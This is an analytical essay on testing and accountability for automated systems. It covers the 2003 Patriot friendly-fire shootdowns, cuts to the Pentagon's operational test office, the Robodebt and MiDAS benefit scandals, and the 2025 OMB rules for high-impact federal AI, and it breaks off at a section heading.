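According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, several faults coincided. The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to match a jet coming in to land.

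The system also relied on identification friend or foe, in which a ground station sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted signal, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery's equipment did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the other aircraft in the area.

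If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

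Commanders then tried to get a second look before any launch by leaving batteries in automatic mode but keeping their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes this arrangement in *Patriot Wars*.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The officer did not know, or forgot in the rush, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. An interceptor launched and, with no ballistic missile to hit, its seeker found an F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, The Register (2004) reported.

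An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft but would have been dangerous if more ballistic missiles had come, because they often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

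### Automation designed for nuclear war

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system shoots unless an operator stops it. The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken launch at that altitude would have mattered little compared with a nuclear strike on a city. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where its radar also picks up friendly aircraft.

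When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed that guidance during the 1991 Gulf War because people could not engage Iraqi Scud missiles quickly enough. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. But according to Hawley, the Army left the war with too much confidence in automatic mode, then reduced its crews' training and experience.

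Hawley warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This account comes from Hawley himself, but an outside panel drew similar conclusions about the automation.

### A fault that exercises had revealed

That panel was a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Defense Secretary. The task force judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. The Army had given its crews a largely automatic system suited to a heavy missile attack, but almost everything in the sky during this war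 was friendly.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500. A trial of 1,000 flights under the same conditions would have had only about a 5% chance of producing a shootdown, and the Army would have needed about 61,000 flights for a 95% chance. The rate per engagement was far higher, since two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged were friendly aircraft.

Exercises revealed the weaknesses that made a shootdown possible, although no affordable trial would have revealed the danger by reproducing one. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of encrypted identification was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown it. Its task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. In a briefing after the shootdowns, an Army organisation also described electronic identification as having "low reliability",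 according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley adds that operational tests after the Gulf War produced some of the same kinds of incident.

The armed forces therefore had good evidence about p(x), the chance of harm, but did not increase x, their spending on care. People who ran an exercise could report the fault, but nobody who read the report had to ground an aircraft, withdraw a battery or pay for a repair. The equipment was also spread across several services and allied countries, so perhaps no single manager expected to take the blame. A Navy submarine can lose permission to dive if it misses its inspections, but the armed forces used Patriot in war despite a known fault.

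The Army has since added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the computer's output. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

### What the test office can do

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5. Officials who bought weapons had also overseen the tests, and this conflict of interest had reportedly put poorly performing weapons into service. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), mentions rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed tests.

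The U.S. Code's *Title 10* defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether typical military users could use the weapon effectively. The armed services run the tests. For a major weapons programme, the law requires these steps:

1. The Director approves the test plan, including its funding, in writing.
2. The service carries out the test. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in roles they would have in combat.
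3. The Director reports whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The congressional defence committees receive exactly the same report as the Defense Secretary. Only then may the department decide to go beyond limited production.

The department may buy a weapon in bulk even if the Director concludes that it failed. It may also send the weapon into combat before the report is ready, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. The Director's strongest power is therefore over the quality of the test, because the service cannot begin testing without an approved plan.

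The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can report directly to the secretary, and has a right to all the test data. The president can remove the Director but must tell Congress why. Like the safety board for nuclear weapons plants, the office relies on making it embarrassing to ignore its warnings.

The programme pays for its own tests, so its manager has a reason to want fewer of them. The Director does not pay for them, so could ask for tests that cost more than they are worth. Military officials have long complained of this. In 1993 a Defense Department advisory panel accused the office of unnecessary oversight and excessive demands for detail. The next year the department asked Congress to reduce the office's powers, but Congress did not do so.

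### Apaches and parachutes

The office started badly. GAO's 1988 report *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* concluded that the tests the office oversaw tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat.

Nine years later, GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined 13 weapons and found that the office had made realistic and thorough testing more likely. The office had pushed for more testing in eight cases, and in five it reached a different conclusion from the service that ran the test. For the new Longbow version of the Apache helicopter, it insisted that a company flying the old model take part in the same exercises. The old helicopters had 34 instances of friendly fire and the new ones had none, a safety difference the Army could not have measured without the comparison.

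The office also forced tests of a mass parachute drop from C-17 transport planes flying in close formation, which the Air Force needed to deliver a brigade. The tests confirmed limits on what the aircraft could do, and in 1997 the Army still had not approved such drops. The finding had consequences in this case because the Army could refuse to let its soldiers jump. GAO warned that the office could not ensure that new weapons were safe or that only proven ones went into full production.

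### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and end its contractor support. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, he wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He put the saving at more than $300 million a year, roughly four-fifths of the office's budget, which CBS News reported as about $377 million.

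There is a reasonable case for a smaller office. The services have their own test agencies, some of the office's work may repeat theirs, and delaying a weapon can also lead to deaths if troops who need it have to fight without it. However, members of Congress complained in their letter that the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had also questioned whether the cuts were wise and said they would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy".

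GAO reviewed the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures for authorised civilian posts show a partial recovery after the first cut:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
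| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The original cut may have been deeper than this. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, also based on GAO's review, gives a starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled.

The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts were one reason, but GAO noted several factors, which according to Breaking Defense included cancelled programmes, mergers and decisions that a programme no longer needed oversight. By GAO's count of posts, the office had about three programmes per post before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and almost four by January 2026.

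Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The office also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that kept the data had to stop work. The memo had also abolished most of the office's senior civilian posts. According to GAO's review, as quoted in the letter from members of Congress, those posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders in charge of weapons programmes.

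Much of this evidence comes from employees who have an interest in a larger office. Still, the department's decision to restore 15 of the 59 lost posts within eight months suggests that 30 people were too few. It may take years to find out whether the cuts let dangerous weapons through, since undocumented faults are hard to count.

### Why AI is harder to test

The law on operational testing assumes that a factory builds a few copies of a weapon, the services test them, and the factory then builds many more. But the department could copy a new AI model to every unit on the same day, and the supplier might replace it a few months later, which would mean testing again. In 1997 the services were already disputing whether the office could demand more tests once full production had begun, and many changes to an AI system will come after that point.

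An AI system may also face conditions that its designers did not expect, as Patriot did over Kuwait. Patriot's criteria were written down, so British investigators could read them and concluded that they were too broad. A neural network learns its criteria from data and nobody writes them down, so testers have to infer them from its mistakes. A model that recognises tanks well in one country's deserts may fail in another country's forests, and testers might not know why.

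Tests need to cover the operators as well as the software. Hawley argues that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice. Air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", but he found that this could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. Tests of an AI weapon that relies on human approval should therefore include unexpected false alarms and measure how many the operators catch in the time they would have in combat.

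Some of the existing rules suit AI well. Under the U.S. Code, a major weapon must complete an operational test, and an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as one.

Hawley complains that the department leaves most testing until a design is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to change it. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's policies for most of its weapons spending still largely omitted practices such as involving testers early. By August 2026 the department had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to the letter from members of Congress. Earlier tests would help with Hegseth's aim of faster delivery, because faults cost less to fix before the design is settled.

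### Programmes outside the test requirement

The strictest testing rules apply only to major programmes. The Defense Department also has a faster route for developing and fielding new equipment, called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to GAO figures quoted in the letter published by Senator Warren's office. The test office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the test office to oversee these programmes.

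Many AI tools could fall outside the rules because they are too small to count as major programmes, especially if the department rents them. They still come under the department's Responsible AI programme, which is separate from the test office. The Director can designate a smaller acquisition programme as major for oversight, so the office could take on more AI systems without a new law. But with 45 civilian posts, it would probably have to neglect other work.

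Outsiders are also less able to learn what the office finds. It must send Congress an annual report that includes an assessment of any waivers of testing rules. By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the unclassified reports from the office's website, according to the same letter. The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, and the members of Congress argued that lawmakers had always intended the public to see that version too.

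Congress has partly pushed back. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, it told the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the act also requires a steering committee of senior officials to develop policy on evaluating AI, among other things. But lawmakers also want new equipment sooner. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists a provision for an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for new capabilities.

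Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defence bill as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. In a House Armed Services Committee draft, section 1512 covers a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, and section 1513 covers an update to policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Such a framework could still require every new version of a model to pass a fixed set of tests, and name an official who must withdraw any version that fails. Nobody seems to have had that duty when the Patriot's identification equipment failed in exercises before 2003.

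## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and Michigan

Australia's welfare department and Michigan's unemployment agency each used an automated system to identify people who had taken benefits they were not entitled to, and both wrongly accused huge numbers of people. As with the Patriot missile, Australian officials had evidence of the fault before they began using the system. Unlike the Patriot's errors, which destroyed the government's own aircraft, the errors in these benefit systems brought in money.

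The Australian system, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, issued fraud findings without human review from October 2013 to August 2015. Its failures affected about 40,000 people.

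Both systems applied fixed rules written by people and learned nothing from data, and anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could find the error by hand. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about how to detect faults in a modern AI model, but better evidence about what officials do after someone has detected one.

### How averaging invents a debt

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The tax office often recorded only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, such as a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

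Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight. Her employer has told the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year, but not when she left.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
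| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | $50 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging makes it look as if the government overpaid her by $450 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. With the 10% penalty that Robodebt could add, the bill would be $6,435.

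Before Robodebt, officials had seldom used averaging, and usually when the recipient agreed that their income had been steady. Staff could also ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). If the recipient did not reply, the averaged figure stood.

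The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, knew how unreliable averaging was. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those its staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the people affected did owe money, but not the amount claimed. In a 2015 pilot covering 2,600 people, about 60% never responded, so averaging would have decided most cases. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from being sent.

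### How Robodebt survived its critics

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised the department that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the plan would need new legislation. Human Services officials then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal for Cabinet and wrote that the way the government assessed income would not change. Social Services took this to mean that Human Services had dropped averaging, and Cabinet approved the plan without new legislation.

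Some staff objected once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. By then newspapers, welfare groups and recipients were criticising Robodebt almost daily. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, made the online system easier to use and brought back a manual step before averaging, but did not end averaging. The government also used the media to counter its critics, including by singling out recipients who had complained.

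The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual government decisions, could cancel a debt but not the scheme. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove that a person owed anything. Human Services neither appealed nor changed its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not cite them, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them. In 2018 Social Services dropped an appeal against another tribunal decision, accepting the loss after a government lawyer warned that the appeal would bring the question of legality into public view.

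The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017 and asked for the legal advice. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a new opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. It also falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme to address the concerns raised in 2014. The Ombudsman's office had two conflicting opinions but did not seek its own. Its report did not address whether averaging was legal, and ministers cited it for years to defend the scheme. The royal commission into Robodebt found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", The Canberra Times reported. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report, then removed it after the new head of Human Services objected.

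Social Services eventually sought outside advice, and in August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft that cast doubt on the scheme's legality. Officials paid the bill but never asked for a final version or showed the minister the draft, and Robodebt continued for more than a year.

Each of these checks relied on someone inside the two departments to act on bad news, and few people there had a reason to. The royal commission concluded that the chief lawyer at Human Services had not recommended independent advice in 2017 because she knew her superiors did not want it. By 2018 a new department head was asking whether the scheme was lawful, but a frank answer would have led people to ask why the lawyer had not given it a year earlier.

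### The cases that ended it

The government could not ignore a court in the same way, so it tried to avoid a ruling. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. Human Services recalculated the debt five days later and eventually cancelled it, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June.

The lawsuits made the government's lawyers properly address whether the scheme was lawful. In March 2019 they advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects, and recommended asking a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the whole scheme. Officials took five months to send the request. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, and in October another barrister advised that the government had no arguable defence against Amato. The minister learned of the opinion on 29 October. On 19 November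 he announced that the government would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

The court ruled for Amato later that month with the government's agreement, so her case ended Robodebt mainly through the threat of a judgment. The government acted on the decisive legal advice almost five years later than it would have if officials had followed their own lawyers in 2014.

### MiDAS

MiDAS looked for differences between what unemployment claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, including weeks without work, the same mistake as Robodebt's. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Anyone who failed to reply within about ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, although fraud normally requires an intention to deceive.

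Michigan's penalties were far harsher than Australia's. A claimant had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest. A disputed US$3,000 could therefore become a debt of US$15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

When the agency later reviewed its findings, it found no fraud in 93% of a first batch of 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone. A larger review of about 40,000 such cases found no fraud in 85%. The agency also reversed 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part, so having a person involved helped but did not make the process reliable.

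Appeal judges overturned individual findings, as the tribunal did in Australia, but claimants had only 30 days to appeal, and many first heard of the accusation when the agency took their money. Legal aid lawyers were the first to see a pattern. In April 2015 the United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued in federal court, and local newspapers covered the story that summer. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August. In October the US Labor Department told states not to rely on computer matches alone, and in 2016 Michigan's auditor general published critical audits, but both came too late to stop the damage. The timing suggests that the federal lawsuit mattered most, although the agency was under pressure from several sources at once.

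### Bauserman and immunity

Stopping MiDAS did not compensate anyone for a lost home or a ruined credit record. Michigan gives its agencies broad immunity from tort liability, so Grant Bauserman, Karl Williams and Teddy Broe relied on the state constitution instead. They argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to respond.

The state first argued that the plaintiffs had filed too late. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals, the Michigan Supreme Court found Bauserman's claim timely but not Williams's. The state then argued that nobody could claim damages for this kind of constitutional violation.

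In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can seek damages from the state for a constitutional violation unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The court also held that governmental immunity is no defence to such a claim, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that the vote was 4–3 and that it was the first time the court had allowed damages on this basis.

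The main argument against the ruling is that legislators, who control public money, should decide when the state pays. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that the US Supreme Court took a similar view of claims under the federal constitution in *Egbert v. Boule*, a few weeks before the ruling. Leaving the decision to legislators is a problem because they had already given the agency immunity, and the people it harmed were mostly out of work and had little influence. A federal agency that ran a system like MiDAS would still have the protection that Michigan lost.

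The case was seven years old when the court ruled, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022). Three months later the state agreed to settle for $20 million, which would be $500 each if divided among all 40,000 people.

### When errors bring in money

The formula used so far treats an accident as a cost to whoever causes it. An agency that collects debts can profit from its errors. Let G be what decision-makers gain from wrongly claimed money, including credit for meeting a savings target. They then minimise

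x + p(x)·(s·H + C − G)

If G is larger than s·H + C, preventing errors leaves officials worse off even when prevention is free. That fits Robodebt's early years better than simple neglect does. Officials could have avoided the errors cheaply by continuing to ask employers for pay records, but they would have lost most of the savings they had promised.

The government budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion over eight years but saved only about $406 million. Running the scheme and then winding it back cost about $971 million, for a net loss of $565 million before the final settlement. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two class action settlements, so it appears to include debts that people never owed.

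In Michigan the penalties went into a fund that could pay for the agency's own administration, so the agency had no financial reason to doubt a sudden rise in fraud findings. This does not prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise money.

Refunds eventually remove the government's gain from wrongly collected money. Michigan returned about $21 million, and Australia promised to repay everything it had collected through income averaging. But a government that returns only what it wrongly took has still had an interest-free loan from some of its poorest citizens. It loses money on its errors only if it must pay damages on top of the refund, and by the time a court awards them, the officials who promised the savings may have left their jobs.

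### What Australia paid in damages

Katherine Prygodicz and other recipients started a class action on the day the minister announced the end of averaging. In November 2020, on the day set for trial, the government settled for $112 million on top of refunds. After legal costs, that came to roughly $260 for each of the 394,000 people who shared it.

The judge who approved the settlement in June 2021 thought it favourable. He considered the claim for the return of money strong, but the government had already paid most of the refunds. He thought the negligence claim was weak because he doubted that the government owed recipients a duty of care when it raised debts. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

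A royal commission, which a new government had promised in its election campaign, published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim against five senior officials for misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to know, or not care, that an act is unlawful and that it is likely to cause harm. In June 2026 Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the first settlement and approved another worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation.

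Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered. Those who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving further loss. Others can claim $1,000 if they show that the accusation harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. Relatives can also claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt contributed to a family member's death. The royal commission knew of several recipients who had died by suicide, and was confident that there had been others.

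The second settlement suggests that how much a government pays depends heavily on what outsiders can find out. The harm was the same in 2021 as in 2026, but the claimants could not prove what officials had known until a political opponent won office and opened the files.

### Whether officials paid

Taxpayers paid both governments' settlements, much as they fund most judgments against US federal agencies. The consequences for individual officials were lighter and came later. The head of Human Services when it designed and launched Robodebt moved in 2017 to lead Social Services, where she stayed until 2021. In 2024 the head of Australia's public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct. Only those still employed faced penalties, such as fines and demotion.

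The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

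The anti-corruption inquiry cleared the other four, including Morrison, who later became prime minister. The royal commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why legislation was no longer needed. The anti-corruption inquiry attributed that failure to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as a rejection of the royal commission's case against him. The two inquiries addressed different questions, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

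In Michigan the governor's administration replaced the director of the unemployment agency in January 2017 and gave her another job in state government.

### Safeguards since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would close the specific gaps that allowed Robodebt to proceed. It recommended that departments sending a proposal to Cabinet attach any legal advice on whether it needs legislation, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission reported that the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman. Australia also replaced its appeals tribunal in October 2024, and the new one must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, which should make it harder to keep a ruling like Carney's out of public view.

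The royal commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language, offer a clear route to a review and publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also suggested a body to audit the systems for technical quality, fairness and bias. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026 (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

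Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt almost at once, because a welfare lawyer could have worked through an example like the one above. Publication would help less with a machine-learning model, because its code does not show why it flagged a particular person. An auditor would need to compare the model's past decisions with a sample of cases that trained staff had worked out independently. Human Services made this kind of comparison in 2014, and an outside auditor who had the power to publish the results could have warned the public before the first letters went out.

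## US rules for high-impact AI in civilian agencies

Since 3 April 2026, US civilian agencies have had to test their riskiest AI systems, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal, or else stop using them. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the federal budget and oversees agency management. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the rules, so the agencies' record is good evidence of what a mandatory safety rule achieves without court enforcement.

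The rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. Russell Vought, OMB's director, sent it to the heads of all executive agencies in April 2025 and gave them a year to comply. OMB also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster.

### Which systems count as high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. That covers effects on civil liberties, health, critical infrastructure, and access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use it presumes to be high-impact, such as detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants, and controlling vehicles that could injure someone.

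The agency classifies its own systems. If an official thinks a use on the list is not high-impact, the official explains why in writing to the chief AI officer, a senior post that every agency must fill. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time, and OMB can ask to see it.

The memorandum does not treat software as AI if people wrote all the rules it follows. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS both worked that way. A federal agency could therefore build a similar debt-collection system today, and none of OMB's safeguards would apply to it.

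### The seven practices

An agency must do seven things for each high-impact use:

1. **Testing before use.** The tests must reflect what the agency expects to happen in the real world. If the supplier will not share its code or data, the agency must test from outside, for example by sending the system queries and checking its answers.
2. **Impact assessment.** Before deployment, the agency must write down the system's purpose, its expected benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system must comment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
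3. **Monitoring.** Staff must keep checking for harm, for changes to the system and for changes in how people use it.
4. **Training.** Operators must learn how to interpret and act on the output of the particular system they use.
5. **Human oversight.** This must suit the use, and the system must have a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Appeals.** People affected must be able to get a timely human review and appeal, "when appropriate".
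7. **Public feedback.** Users and the public must have a way to comment, again where appropriate.

The signature lets investigators later name the person who accepted the risk, which raises C, the decision-maker's personal loss from an accident. But OMB wants the signature to come from the "lowest appropriate level", and preferably from someone responsible for the system's results, who will usually want it used. The reviewer can criticise the assessment but cannot block the system, whereas an independent engineer in the Navy's submarine safety programme has that power.

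If a high-impact use does not meet the practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it, with two exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it, though staff should still follow the practices where they can. The chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the practices, and cannot delegate that power. A waiver requires a written risk assessment of the particular system, which must find that the practice would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The chief AI officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

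Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, and of each decision that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact. They must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets them withhold details that are legally exempt from disclosure, but they may not do so to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

Many of these rules date from the Biden administration. M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in March 2024. It merged the earlier memorandum's separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. OMB kept most of the practices but dropped a duty to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them.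 That makes the right to appeal less useful, since people may not know there was an AI output to challenge. OMB also removed the option to request an extension of up to a year, so no agency could get one for the April 2026 deadline.

### What agencies did by the deadline

FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, asked 28 agencies how they had complied. It reported that some had finished, some had reclassified their systems, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

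| Agency | Position soon after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or stopped anything that fell short |
| State | Retired one of three high-impact uses; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
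| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; had not finished work on its one deployed high-impact use |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs has the most high-impact AI uses of any agency, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, so its compliance matters more than the Labor Department's. Its compliance is also hard to check, and Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, noticed that the department published more about its safeguards in 2024 than it has since.

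Three agencies reported no high-impact uses. One was the Small Business Administration, whose inspector general later told it to classify such uses better, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. It described one, in which the Energy Department waived the independent review for a Los Alamos tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, which would have exempted it from the review anyway.

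An agency can avoid the seven practices required for high-impact AI more easily by deciding that a system is not high-impact than by seeking a waiver. A waiver lifts only the practices it names, and the chief AI officer has to justify it with a risk assessment and renew it every year. A decision that the system is not high-impact lifts all seven practices and never expires. The small number of waivers, compared with the thousands the Space Shuttle flew with, therefore offers limited reassurance. The risks that agencies have accepted without safeguards are more likely to be in systems they classified as not high-impact than in systems with waivers.

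### The meaning of "principal basis"

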